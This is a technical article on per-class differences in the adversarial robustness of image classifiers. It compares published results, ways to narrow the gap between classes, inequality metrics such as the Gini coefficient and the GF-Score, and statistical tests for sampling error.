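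The scores are 80/145 = 55% for cat, 24% for deer and 21% for ship.

The CFPS is a share of the errors, so the scores always add up to 100%. If a developer halved every error count in the table, no CFPS would change. To measure how often the model mistakes inputs from other classes for a given class, one can instead divide that class's false positives by the number of those inputs. That gives 80/200 = 40% for cat, 17.5% for deer and 15% for ship, and these rates fall when the model improves.

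Medi and colleagues found a similar pattern in real CIFAR-10 models under PGD at 8/255. Deer had the fewest correct classifications, and cat was the most common wrong prediction. Because that attack was untargeted, they also ran a targeted attack on a single model at 2/255, which succeeded more often when the target was "cat" than when it was "deer".

Their accuracy charts are easy to misread, because their "class-wise accuracy" for class k also counts an input from another class as correct whenever the model doesn't label it k. In the invented matrix, this formula would give deer 65% and cats 57%, although deer have the lower robust accuracy.

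A matrix that combines several attacks also needs a rule for images that different attacks push into different classes. One option is to record the prediction from the first successful attack.

### How large the gaps are

Two groups reported large gaps in robustness between classes in 2020. For *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) wrote down their questions and methods before running the main experiments. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, their model had an average robust accuracy of 48.8%, and its weakest class was more than 30 percentage points lower. The training set had the same number of images of each class, so a shortage of examples can't explain the difference.

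Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, compared standard and adversarial training on the same network. These are their results for four CIFAR-10 classes, converted from error rates, with PGD at 8/255 as the attack:

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, standard training | 88.7% | 90.0% | 98.2% | 96.5% |
| Clean accuracy, adversarial training | 65.2% | 73.1% | 93.9% | 93.6% |
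| Robust accuracy, standard training | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Robust accuracy, adversarial training | 17.3% | 33.6% | 65.7% | 59.2% |

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy on the cat class by 23.5 points and raises robust accuracy by only 17.3 points. For the car class, it lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 65.7 points.

The robustness gap between cars and cats is 48.4 points, of which 28.7 are present in clean accuracy. The rest comes from the attack, which succeeds on about 73% of the cats and 30% of the cars that the model classifies correctly before the attack. Reporting clean accuracy for each class lets readers separate these two parts.

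The standard model has no robustness gap between classes, but only because the attack breaks every image. Pethick and colleagues tested a model with standard training at several attack budgets and found that its classes differ in robustness too. The gap between classes therefore depends on ε, as the ranking of models does.

ImageNet results show the same effect. In *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) measured the standard deviation of per-class error rates under PGD. It was 4.7 percentage points for a standard model and 15.8 for an adversarially trained one. But the standard model misclassified 94% of attacked images, compared with 70% for the adversarially trained model, so the standard model's smaller spread mostly reflects high error rates across all classes.

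In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) compared classes within six datasets. The largest gap in robust accuracy between classes was about 6 points on MNIST, where overall robust accuracy was above 95%, and 40 to 50 points on CIFAR-10 and similar datasets. It reached 80 points on ImageNet, where they plotted 12 randomly chosen classes.

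They also tested four CIFAR-10 defences with five attacks. Car was the most robust class and cat the least robust in all 20 combinations. Here are the results for ordinary adversarial training:

| Attack | Overall | Car | Cat | Class gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples made on another model | 80.2% | 87.7% | 68.3% | 19.4 |
| FGSM (a single gradient step) | 65.5% | 81.2% | 41.5% | 39.7 |
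| Carlini–Wagner | 57.1% | 79.5% | 37.7% | 41.8 |
| 𝒩Attack (black-box, using queries) | 56.1% | 77.7% | 31.4% | 46.3 |
| PGD | 52.1% | 71.6% | 25.3% | 46.3 |

Replacing FGSM with PGD lowers measured robustness by 9.6 points for cars and 16.2 points for cats. One likely reason is that more of the cat images lie close to a decision boundary, so a better search finds adversarial examples for more of them. A weak attack can therefore substantially overestimate robustness for the weakest class while giving a roughly correct figure for the strongest.

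Pethick and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 model whose robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was about 74% for its best class, 23% for its worst and 51% on average. AutoAttack lowered the average by 5 points, to 46.4%, but cut worst-class accuracy almost in half, to 12.6%. On CIFAR-100, average accuracy under PGD was 28% and worst-class accuracy was zero.

The gap in robustness between classes is better established than which class is weakest. In Pethick and colleagues' model, the two weakest classes were only about one point apart. Tian and colleagues also tried a version of PGD that rescales the logits, which lowered robust accuracy against one defence by 24.9 points for deer and 16.9 for cats. Differences like these may explain why Medi and colleagues found deer weakest, although cats are weakest in most studies.

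The gap does not appear to have closed for models with standard adversarial training. The 2025 model that scored 71.9% for ships and 21.2% for cats has a gap of 50.7 points, about the same as Pethick and colleagues found two years earlier with a network of the same design. In 2026, Shah and colleagues still treated class disparity as an open problem and listed several new attempts to reduce it.

For the models at the top of the RobustBench leaderboard, the overall score does not determine robust accuracy in each class. A robust accuracy of 73.71% on CIFAR-10 could mean 73.71% in every class, or 81.9% in nine classes and zero in the tenth.

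### Why some classes are weaker

Xu and colleagues explain the gap with a simple model of class difficulty, in which a linear classifier separates two classes. The points of one class lie close to their centre, while those of the other are more spread out.

Suppose the points lie on a line, with centres at −2 and 2 and standard deviations of 1 and 2, and the classes are equally common. The boundary that makes the fewest clean errors is at −0.34. If an attacker can move every point by 1, the boundary that makes the fewest errors under attack is at 0.24, closer to the centre of the spread-out class. The resulting accuracies are:

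| Boundary | Clean, compact class | Clean, spread-out class | Robust, compact class | Robust, spread-out class | Robust average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.34 (standard) | 95.2% | 87.9% | 74.5% | 74.9% | 74.7% |
| 0.24 (robust) | 98.7% | 81.1% | 89.2% | 64.8% | 77.0% |

The robust boundary improves the average by 2.3 points but creates a 24-point gap between two classes that were about equally robust before. This gap results from minimising the average error when one class is harder than the other, and can occur without any mistake in training.

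Xu and colleagues prove that the boundary moves this way for linear classifiers and data of this form. Their result shows how adversarial training can widen a gap between classes, but not that the cat class is weak because its images are more varied.

Another explanation is that some classes resemble each other. Tian and colleagues attacked all 1,000 cats in the CIFAR-10 test set, using a model trained with TRADES, a common variant of adversarial training. The model labelled them as follows:

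| Prediction | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 710 | 262 |
| Dog | 88 | 254 |
| Frog | 64 | 139 |
| Deer | 38 | 113 |
| Bird | 43 | 82 |
| Horse | 15 | 53 |
| The four vehicle classes together | 42 | 97 |

In 641 of the 738 errors under attack, the model predicts another animal. Benz and colleagues saw a similar pattern on clean CIFAR-100 images, where most confusions are between related classes, such as kinds of people.

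Tian and colleagues also ran experiments that changed the classes, which can test whether similarity causes the weakness in a way that a pattern of errors can't. In one, they removed all dog images from the training set and retrained the model. The retrained model correctly labelled 119 of 200 attacked cat images that the original model had labelled "dog". It mislabelled the other 81, so the presence of a similar class explains much of this confusion but not all of it.

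Image backgrounds also affect per-class robustness. When Tian and colleagues replaced the background of every cat image with plain white, robust accuracy for cats rose from 26.2% to 40.3%, while clean accuracy rose only from 71.0% to 74.2%. When they gave MNIST digits coloured backgrounds, attacks mostly made the model confuse digits with matching backgrounds. The MNIST test probably exaggerates the effect, because its perturbation budget of 0.5 was large enough to turn a digit uniformly grey.

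The choice of network seems to have much less effect on which classes are weak. Benz and colleagues measured how far each class's clean accuracy was above or below the average in different CIFAR-10 networks. They then compared the networks using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two networks have the same pattern of strong and weak classes. Every pair scored above 0.93. Changing the optimiser or learning rate schedule also made little difference.

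The evidence suggests that the data largely determine which classes are weak, while adversarial training increases their disadvantage. Benz and colleagues' worst class was about 9 percentage points below average in clean accuracy after standard training and about 30 points below after adversarial training. It is harder to tell whether a class is weak because it is difficult or because it resembles other classes, since a varied class and a class with close neighbours both have many images near a decision boundary.

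### What it costs to strengthen the weakest class

The usual remedy is to give weak classes more weight during training. Benz and colleagues adjusted the weights after every pass through the training data, raising them for classes below the average and lowering them for the rest. The gap between the worst class and the average shrank from more than 30 points to about 15, but more than half of that reduction came from the average falling from 48.8% to 40.2%. The worst class rose by only about 7 points.

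Xu and colleagues' method, Fair Robust Learning, measures each class's error on separate validation images. If a class's error exceeds the average by more than a set margin, such as 5 points, the method gives the class more weight, a larger perturbation budget in training, or both. The larger budget was important because, with more weight alone, attacks on correctly classified deer succeeded less often but the model misclassified more clean images of deer.

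With both changes, worst-class robust accuracy rose from 17.3% to 30.5%, and average robust accuracy rose from 43.6% to 47.3%. Whether the average improves depends on the baseline. A TRADES model in the same comparison had an average of 50.7% and a worst class of 22.4%. Compared with that model, Fair Robust Learning is 8.1 points higher for the worst class and 3.4 points lower on average.

Pethick and colleagues instead change how often each class appears in training. Half of the training images come equally from all classes, and the other half come mostly from classes with high error. On CIFAR-10, this raised worst-class accuracy under PGD from 23.5% to 32.0% and lowered average accuracy from 51.4% to 50.1%. Over three training runs, mean worst-class accuracy rose from 20.7% to 30.8%, but it varied between runs far more than average accuracy did.

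Developers can get part of this gain without a new training method by changing which version of the model they keep. They usually save a model at several points during training and keep the version with the highest average robust accuracy on validation images. When Pethick and colleagues instead kept the version with the highest worst-class accuracy, ordinary adversarial training reached 28.6% for its worst class and 49.1% on average. A fair comparison should therefore use the same selection rule for every method.

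Li and Liu (2023), in *WAT*, compared several methods under AutoAttack at 8/255. Their own method, worst-class adversarial training (WAT), increases the weight of classes that have had high losses on validation images. These are their CIFAR-10 results for one network:

| Method | Average | Worst class | Change in average | Change in worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 48.64% | 21.7% | – | – |
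| Fair Robust Learning, weight and budget | 45.94% | 26.1% | −2.70 | +4.4 |
| Weighting by Benz and colleagues | 40.32% | 29.2% | −8.32 | +7.5 |
| WAT | 46.04% | 30.1% | −2.60 | +8.4 |
| WAT, faster changes in weight | 43.98% | 31.1% | −4.66 | +9.4 |

WAT outperforms Fair Robust Learning and the weighting method from Benz and colleagues on both measures. Changing its weights faster raises the worst class's score by another point but lowers the average by another two.

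A drop of 2.6 points in the average over ten classes is a net loss of 26 points. The class that was weakest under TRADES gained at least 8.4 points, so the other nine must have lost at least 3.8 points each on average. With Benz and colleagues' weighting, they lost at least 10 points each on average.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on which inputs the attacker uses. If the weakest class gained exactly 8.4 points and the other nine are equally common, WAT has higher overall robust accuracy than TRADES when the weakest class makes up more than about 31% of the attacked inputs. WAT is clearly better against an attacker who always chooses the weakest class.

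With TRADES, using a larger network raised average robustness from 48.64% to 51.22%, but robustness for the worst class fell slightly, from 21.7% to 20.9%. With WAT, the larger network reached 49.12% on average and 30.7% for the worst class.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic. In *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning*, they report that two passes through the training data can make an existing robust model fair without lowering its overall clean or robust accuracy. This is possible if the original model could still improve in both respects, as Xu and colleagues' first baseline could. The result doesn't show that a model with the best achievable average could be made fair without lowering that average.

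Worst-class results are harder to interpret when a dataset has many classes. Pethick and colleagues' method raised worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 0% to 4%, but each class has only 100 test images, so the difference is four images. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) therefore reports results for the weakest 10% of classes on that dataset instead of the single worst class.

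Amerehi and Healy report a much larger improvement on ImageNet. Adding labels for image transformations to adversarial training cut the error rate under PGD from 70.3% to 32.7% and the clean error rate from 32.2% to 26.7%. The standard deviation across classes barely changed, falling from 15.8 to 15.3 points. The new model's error rate rises only 6 points under attack, even though the attack budget is almost twice the usual one for ImageNet. Gradient masking could explain this, and PGD was the only adversarial attack they used, so the results need checking with stronger attacks.

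Too much weight on one class can also greatly reduce a model's accuracy on the others. In an experiment with standard training, Benz and colleagues gave cats 100 times the weight of any other class. Clean accuracy for cats rose from 83.7% to 97.0%, but overall accuracy fell from 92.9% to 60.9%, so average accuracy on the other nine classes fell from about 94% to 57%. The model was probably labelling many other images "cat". A model that always predicts "cat" would have 100% robust accuracy for cats, so after any training that favours a class, the evaluator should check that class's column in the confusion matrix as well as its row.

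## Summarising differences between classes in one number

A comparison of 17 models on CIFAR-10 produces 170 per-class scores, too many to compare by eye. Evaluators therefore often reduce each model's ten scores to one number that describes how much those scores differ. Several formulas do this, and they can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

### Five formulas and what they leave out

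Suppose a model has K classes with robustness scores a₁ to a_K, and m is their mean.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Minimum | lowest a |
| Class gap | highest a − lowest a |
| Variance | mean of (a − m)² over the classes; its square root is the standard deviation |
| Gini coefficient | sum of \|aᵢ − aⱼ\| over all ordered pairs of classes / (2K²m) |
| Penalised mean | m − λ × class gap |

The Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, is the average absolute difference between the scores of two randomly chosen classes, divided by twice the mean score. The same class can be chosen twice. The coefficient is 0 when all classes have the same score. With ten classes, its maximum is 0.9, which occurs when only one class has any robustness. *Discovering the Hidden Role of Gini Index In Prompt-based Classification* (2026) reports 0.67 for a language model's class accuracies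 on one task, where the best class was 3.8 times as accurate as the average.

Here are five invented models with four classes each. All figures except the Gini coefficient are in percentage points, and λ is 0.5.

| Model | Robust accuracy by class | Mean | Minimum | Gap | Standard deviation | Gini | Penalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 60, 60, 60 | 50 | 20 | 40 | 17.3 | 0.15 | 30 |
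| B | 40, 40, 40, 80 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 17.3 | 0.15 | 30 |
| C | 20, 20, 60, 60 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20.0 | 0.25 | 20 |
| D | 10, 30, 30, 30 | 25 | 10 | 20 | 8.7 | 0.15 | 15 |
| E | 0, 40, 40, 40 | 30 | 0 | 40 | 17.3 | 0.25 | 10 |

The minimum is the same for A and C, although C has two weak classes and A has one. When it is the only metric, improving any class except the weakest doesn't raise the score. This is reasonable when an attacker can choose the class.

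The class gap is 40 points for every model except D. It doesn't reflect the classes between the extremes or the overall level of robustness. The standard deviation uses every class but counts a class far above the mean the same as one equally far below it, so it is the same for A, which has one weak class, and B, which has one strong class. The Gini coefficient is also the same for both, even though B's weakest class is twice as robust as A's.

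The penalised mean does take the overall level into account, but somebody has to choose λ, the weight given to the gap. At λ = 0.5, a model must gain half a point of average robustness to make up for each extra point of gap. The penalised mean can also rise when a model gets worse. If B's best class fell from 80% to 40% and its other classes stayed the same, its penalised mean would rise from 30 to 40.

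### The GF-Score

Shah and colleagues published the GF-Score in April 2026. It applies four of these formulas to the GREAT Score, which is the average of a confidence-based score for each image. They group the images by true class and average the scores within each group. As with robust accuracy, the average of the class scores, weighted by class size, equals the overall score. They report that this holds "with zero numerical error" for all 22 models they tested, but it is true of any average, so the result only tests whether their code computes the scores correctly.

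The Robustness Disparity Index is the class gap, and the Worst-Case Class Robustness is the minimum across classes. The other two measures are the Normalized Robustness Gini Coefficient and the Fairness-Penalized GREAT Score, which is the penalised mean with λ = 0.5.

These are the class scores for two of their 17 CIFAR-10 models:

| Model | Plane | Car | Bird | Cat | Deer | Dog | Frog | Horse | Ship | Truck |
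|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augustin2020 | 0.526 | 0.652 | 0.440 | 0.218 | 0.419 | 0.336 | 0.537 | 0.582 | 0.584 | 0.588 |
| Wu2020 | 0.104 | 0.134 | 0.078 | 0.062 | 0.091 | 0.047 | 0.097 | 0.158 | 0.116 | 0.158 |

The next table summarises them. The standard deviations and the ratios in the last row were calculated from the class scores.

| Measure | Augustin2020 | Wu2020 |
|---|---|---|
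| Mean | 0.488 | 0.105 |
| Minimum | 0.218 (cat) | 0.047 (dog) |
| Class gap | 0.435 | 0.111 |
| Standard deviation | 0.127 | 0.036 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.142 | 0.194 |
| Penalised mean | 0.488 − 0.5 × 0.435 = 0.271 | 0.105 − 0.5 × 0.111 = 0.049 |
| Best class / worst class | 3.0 | 3.4 |

Augustin2020's class gap is four times as large as Wu2020's, so its classes are much less equal by that measure. Wu2020's classes are less equal by the Gini coefficient because, although they are closer together in absolute terms, they are further apart in proportion to their average.

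Augustin2020 and Wu2020 are about equally hard to attack, with robust accuracies of 72.91% and 73.66% on RobustBench. In the tables of Li and colleagues, they score 0.569 and 0.128 before calibration but 1.199 and 1.110 after it. Most of the difference in their means therefore reflects how confident the models are, and their class gaps depend on the same confidence scale. Shah and colleagues computed their published gaps and Gini coefficients before calibration. Per-class robust accuracy under attack would make a comparison of gaps between models more convincing.

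The per-class scores are more useful for comparing classes within one model. Cat is the weakest class in 13 of the 17 models and dog in the other four, which fits the attack results in most earlier studies.

Shah and colleagues describe the minimum as the certified robustness level "guaranteed for every class", but the GREAT Score isn't a guarantee for the deployed classifier, so the minimum isn't either. Even a valid bound on a class's average wouldn't guarantee robustness for any single image in that class.

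### Are more robust models less equal?

Shah and colleagues conclude that more robust models tend to have greater disparity between classes. They base this on the class gap. Their tables also list the Gini coefficient, so the finding can be tested with both. These are Spearman rank correlations calculated from their figures for the 17 CIFAR-10 models:

| Measure of robustness | Correlation with class gap | Correlation with Gini coefficient |
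|---|---|---|
| Mean GREAT Score | +0.90 | −0.81 |
| Robust accuracy on RobustBench | +0.60 | −0.67 |

More robust models have larger gaps but lower Gini coefficients, whichever measure of robustness is used. On ImageNet, the two measures of inequality give exactly opposite rankings:

| Model | Robust accuracy | Mean score | Minimum | Class gap | Gini | Penalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
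| Salman_WRN50-2 | 38.14% | 0.545 | 0.009 | 1.231 | 0.299 | −0.070 |
| Salman_R50 | 34.96% | 0.444 | 0.003 | 1.198 | 0.350 | −0.155 |
| Engstrom2019 | 29.22% | 0.446 | 0.003 | 1.196 | 0.361 | −0.152 |
| Wong2020 | 26.24% | 0.360 | 0.000 | 1.148 | 0.388 | −0.214 |
| Salman_R18 | 25.32% | 0.280 | 0.000 | 1.126 | 0.454 | −0.283 |

The explanation is the difference between absolute and relative inequality. *Inequality Measurement for Bounded Variables* (Permanyer, Seth and Yalonetzky, 2025) defines an absolute index as one that stays the same when every value rises by the same amount, and a relative index as one that stays the same when every value changes in the same proportion. The class gap and the standard deviation are absolute, and the Gini coefficient is relative. Among the invented models, D is A with every score halved, which reduces the gap from 40 to 20 and leaves the Gini coefficient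 at 0.15. E is A with 20 points subtracted from every class's score, which leaves the gap at 40 and raises the Gini coefficient to 0.25.

So the data support the narrower claim that more robust models have larger absolute differences between classes. But on ImageNet, the rising gap in the table mostly means that the best class got better. With 1,000 classes, every model has a class that scores close to zero, so the gap is almost the same as the best class's score. That score is also near its ceiling of 1.253.

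The zeros in the table also need careful interpretation, because an image scores zero if the model misclassifies it before any attack. A class average that rounds to 0.000 means the model misclassified nearly all of that class's clean images, or classified them correctly by a tiny margin. A table of clean accuracy by class would probably have shown the same problem.

### Choosing between absolute and relative measures

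Researchers who study health inequality have argued for years about whether to use absolute or relative measures. *On the choice of absolute or relative inequality measures* (Asada, 2010) summarises a recommendation by Sam Harper and colleagues to use relative measures if inequality is the only concern and absolute measures if the overall level also matters. People evaluating robustness nearly always care about the overall level, which favours absolute measures. Absolute differences are also easier to act on, since a gap of 40 percentage points means 40 more errors per 100 attacked inputs in the weaker class than in the stronger one.

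But absolute differences also depend on the overall level. Houweling, Kunst and colleagues (2007), in *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities*, compared rich and poor groups in 43 countries. Absolute differences tended to be small where the overall rate was very low or very high, and largest in between. This is partly arithmetic. If half the population is poor and overall vaccination coverage is 90%, the gap can't exceed 20 points. Likewise, a classifier that fails on every attacked image has no gap between classes, so we should expect the gap to widen somewhat as robustness rises from zero towards the middle of the range.

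Houweling and colleagues suggest asking whether the group with less inequality could have reached the other's level of inequality, given its own average. Wu2020 could have, because ten scores with a mean of 0.105 can be as much as 1.05 apart, far more than Augustin2020's gap of 0.435. Wu2020's low mean therefore does not force its gap to be small, though Houweling and colleagues found that differences tend to follow the overall level even where no ceiling applies.

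Relative measures react strongly to small changes when the mean is small, as *Quantifying Inequalities in Childhood Immunization Using Summary Measures of Health Inequality* found in data from 92 countries. If the truck class gained 0.05 in Wu2020, the model's Gini coefficient would rise from 0.194 to 0.227. The same gain for the best class in Augustin2020 would raise that model's Gini coefficient only from 0.142 to 0.150.

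The other problem is that the answer can change when one counts failures instead of successes. Houweling and colleagues found that in Brazil, rich women were only 1.38 times as likely as poor women to have a skilled attendant at a birth, but poor women were over 20 times as likely as rich women to have none.

Amerehi and Healy's ImageNet comparison of standard and adversarial training shows the same effect in robustness. The last three rows were calculated from their results.

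| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate under PGD | 94% | 70.3% |
| Standard deviation across classes | 4.7 points | 15.8 points |
| Standard deviation / mean accuracy | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Standard deviation / mean error rate | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Standard deviation / largest possible | 0.20 | 0.35 |

Adversarial training makes the differences between classes smaller relative to accuracy but larger relative to the error rate, even though both rows describe the same models.

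Permanyer and colleagues avoid this by dividing the inequality by the largest amount possible at the same mean. For the standard deviation of accuracies between 0 and 100%, that maximum is √(m × (100 − m)), where m is the mean, and it occurs when every class is at either 0 or 100%. The result is the same for accuracies and errors. By this measure, adversarial training made the classes less equal. For the GREAT Scores of Augustin2020 and Wu2020, whose upper limit is 1.253, the same calculation gives 0.21 and 0.10 respectively, again agreeing with the class gap. The measure still makes the value judgement that all cases of maximum inequality are equally bad, whatever their mean.

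According to *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends*, reviews of health inequality typically recommend reporting both absolute and relative measures. When there are only ten classes, reporting the score for each class is better still. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) found that the Gini coefficient of class accuracies rose as neurons were removed from a network. The paper also plotted the accuracy of every class to check that this wasn't just an effect of lower overall accuracy, and the plots showed a few classes losing much more than the rest.

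### How the penalty changes the ranking

Shah and colleagues say that rankings "shift substantially" under the penalised mean. Augustin2020 falls from second to fifth of the 17 CIFAR-10 models, and Wu2020 rises from sixteenth to fourteenth. Engstrom2019 moves the most, from thirteenth to last. But the rankings before and after the penalty have a correlation of 0.93, and the same model comes first in both.

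To see how much depends on λ, one can find the value at which two models tie:

λ = difference in means / difference in gaps

Augustin2020 ranks above Wu2020 until λ reaches (0.488 − 0.105) / (0.435 − 0.111), or about 1.18, where they tie. Wu2020 ranks higher beyond that point, but both scores are negative there. Augustin2020 is fifth for any λ between about 0.23 and 1.18, so its fall doesn't depend on choosing exactly 0.5. It does depend on the models' confidence scales, which affect both the means and the gaps.

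On ImageNet, every penalised score is negative, because the smallest gap is 1.126, which makes the penalty at least 0.563, and the highest mean is 0.545. All five scores would be positive with λ below about 0.25 and negative with λ above about 0.44. A negative score has no meaning as a distance, and it doesn't mean that a model is worse than one with no robustness, even though a model with no robustness would have a mean and gap of 0 and so a penalised score of 0, higher than all five.

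The penalised mean can also reward damage in models other than model B. Lowering the score of the single best class by one point lowers the mean by 1/K points and the penalty by λ points, as long as that class remains the best. The penalised mean therefore rises whenever λ is above 1/K, which is 0.1 for ten classes and 0.001 for 1,000. If Augustin2020's car score fell from 0.652 to 0.588, level with trucks, its penalised mean would rise from 0.271 to 0.297.

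Shah and colleagues say they adapted their formula from the Inequality-adjusted Human Development Index, which discounts a country's development for inequality. But the United Nations computes that index with geometric means (multiplying the values and taking a root) instead of subtracting a gap. The geometric mean of the ten class scores is 0.467 for Augustin2020 and 0.098 for Wu2020. The geometric mean can't be negative, and making a class worse never raises it. But one class with a score of exactly zero makes the whole result zero, which is a real risk with 1,000 classes.

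Multiplying the mean by (1 − Gini) avoids both problems. The product is the average score of the weaker of two randomly chosen classes. With ten classes, the weakest gets 19% of the weight and the strongest gets 1%. These weights are still a choice, but they are all positive, so damage to any class lowers the product. It is 0.419 for Augustin2020 and 0.085 for Wu2020, and ranges from 0.153 to 0.382 for the ImageNet models.

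### A perfect correlation on five models

Shah and colleagues calibrated the ImageNet scores on clean accuracy, which gave a temperature of 0.10. This raised the correlation with RobustBench's ranking from 0.900 to 1.000, which they call perfect agreement.

The improvement comes from swapping two models, Salman_R50 and Engstrom2019, whose uncalibrated scores were 0.444 and 0.446. Five models can be put in 120 different orders, so a random order would match perfectly less than 1% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but there is a simpler one in the accuracies that Croce and colleagues list on RobustBench:

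| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Calibrated score | 1.253 × clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salman_WRN50-2 | 68.46% | 38.14% | 0.800 | 0.858 |
| Salman_R50 | 64.02% | 34.96% | 0.730 | 0.802 |
| Engstrom2019 | 62.56% | 29.22% | 0.717 | 0.784 |
| Wong2020 | 55.62% | 26.24% | 0.591 | 0.697 |
| Salman_R18 | 52.92% | 25.32% | 0.575 | 0.663 |

Clean accuracy alone ranks the five models in the same order as robust accuracy. Any score tuned to reproduce that order will have a correlation of 1.000 with robust accuracy, whether or not it measures robustness. The low temperature makes this worse because it pushes the scores towards 1.253 times clean accuracy, and the calibrated scores are already 85% to 93% of that value.

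On the 17 CIFAR-10 models, clean accuracy alone has a correlation of 0.86 with RobustBench's ranking, about the same as the 0.871 reported for the calibrated score. The calibrated scores in the paper's table don't reproduce that 0.871. Their correlation with clean accuracy is 0.71, down from 0.83 before calibration. Calibration is supposed to maximise this correlation, and the search range included the original temperature of 1, so the listed scores can't be the result of the procedure as described.

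Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the link between clean accuracy and robustness may not hold across very different architectures. It also fails for models without a defence. RobustBench lists a ResNet-50 with standard training that correctly classifies 76.52% of clean ImageNet images but none of the attacked ones. Ranking by clean accuracy would put it ahead of all five models above.

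## Sampling error in overall and per-class results

These scores come from a limited set of test images, and a different set of the same size would give slightly different scores. This *sampling error* is small for an overall score on 10,000 images. It is much larger for a single class, and it tends to exaggerate the gap between the best and worst classes.

### The margin of error of one result

Treat the n test images as a random sample of the images the model might meet, and let p be the share that it classifies correctly under attack. The *standard error* is the typical distance between p and the true share in the whole population of images:

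standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

About 95% of samples give a p within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so p ± 1.96 standard errors is an approximate *95% confidence interval*. The leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 73.71% on 10,000 images, which gives a standard error of 0.44 percentage points and a margin of error of about 0.9 points. For one class of 1,000 images with robust accuracy near 50%, the margin is about 3.1 points. Halving the margin requires four times as many images.

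The formula breaks down near 0% and 100%. The CIFAR-100 model that Pethick and colleagues tested got none of the 100 images in its worst class right under attack, which gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. The *Wilson interval* avoids this by including every true value that would have put the observed p within 1.96 of its own standard errors. With z = 1.96, its limits are

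(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Correct under attack | Simple interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7,371 of 10,000 | 72.8% to 74.6% | 72.8% to 74.6% |
| 500 of 1,000 | 46.9% to 53.1% | 46.9% to 53.1% |
| 4 of 100 | 0.2% to 7.8% | 1.6% to 9.8% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% |

The last two rows are the worst-class results on CIFAR-100 with and without Pethick and colleagues' training method. The two Wilson intervals overlap, so some of the improvement from 0% to 4% could be due to chance.

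Sampling error can also change a ranking. Li and colleagues ranked ImageNet models by accuracy under AutoAttack on 10,000 images drawn at random from the 50,000 available, and repeated this 100 times. The correlation between these rankings and the ranking on all 50,000 images was only about 0.91.

### Comparing two models on the same images

In the April 2026 version of the RobustBench table, the third and fifth CIFAR-10 models have robust accuracies of 71.59% and 70.69%, a difference of 0.9 points. If each model had been tested on its own random sample of 10,000 images, the standard error of the difference would be the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. The margin of error would then be 1.3 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

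But both models were tested on the same images. An image that is hard for one robust model is often hard for another, and this shared difficulty cancels out when the models are compared image by image. *McNemar's test* does so by looking only at the images on which the models disagree. Let b be the number on which only the first model is robust, and c the number on which only the second is. If the models are equally robust, each disagreement is like a coin toss, and b and c should be similar. The test statistic is

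z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 would arise by chance about 5% of the time. The difference in robust accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n. When there are only a few disagreements, computing the coin-toss probabilities exactly is better.

Suppose model A is robust on 500 of 1,000 images and model B on 470. Two invented records with these same totals lead to different conclusions:

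| | Mostly the same failures | Mostly different failures |
|---|---|---|
| Both robust | 450 | 250 |
| Only A robust | 50 | 250 |
| Only B robust | 20 | 220 |
| Neither robust | 480 | 280 |
| z | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| 95% interval for A − B | 1.4 to 4.6 points | −1.2 to 7.2 points |

A is clearly more robust in the first record, but the difference in the second could be due to chance. The unpaired formula would give a margin of 4.4 points for both records, which is too wide to show the difference in the first.

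Published totals give b − c but not b + c, so the test needs each model's result on each image. For the third and fifth models on RobustBench, b − c is 90, so the difference is significant if they disagree on fewer than about 2,100 images. If their failures were unrelated, they would disagree on about 4,100. The real number is probably lower, but it can't be calculated from the totals. The fourth and fifth models are 38 images apart, so their difference is significant only if they disagree on fewer than about 380. The first and third are 212 apart, which is significant however often they disagree.

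The same test can compare two models on one class, but comparing two classes within one model requires the unpaired formula because the classes contain different images. For two classes of 1,000 images with scores near 25%, the margin of error on the difference is 3.8 percentage points.

### Why the worst class looks worse than it is

Suppose a model has a true robust accuracy of 50% in each of ten classes. In a test, some classes will score a little above 50% and others a little below by chance, so the observed gap between the best and worst classes will almost never be zero.

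When every class has the same true accuracy and the same number of images, the average observed gap is

expected gap = standard error × W(K)

where W(K) is the average distance between the largest and smallest of K independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. It can be computed as

W(K) = ∫ [1 − Φ(x)ᴷ − (1 − Φ(x))ᴷ] dx

Here Φ(x) is the probability that one draw falls below x. The bracketed expression is the probability that x lies between the smallest and largest draws, because it excludes the cases where all K draws fall on the same side of x. Integrating this probability over all x gives the average distance between the smallest and largest draws.

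| Classes | Images per class | Standard error | W(K) | Expected gap | Expected worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.58 points | 3.08 | 4.9 points | 47.6% |
| 10 | 100 | 5.00 points | 3.08 | 15.4 points | 42.3% |
| 100 | 100 | 5.00 points | 5.02 | 25.1 points | 37.5% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 7.07 points | 6.48 | 45.8 points | 27.1% |

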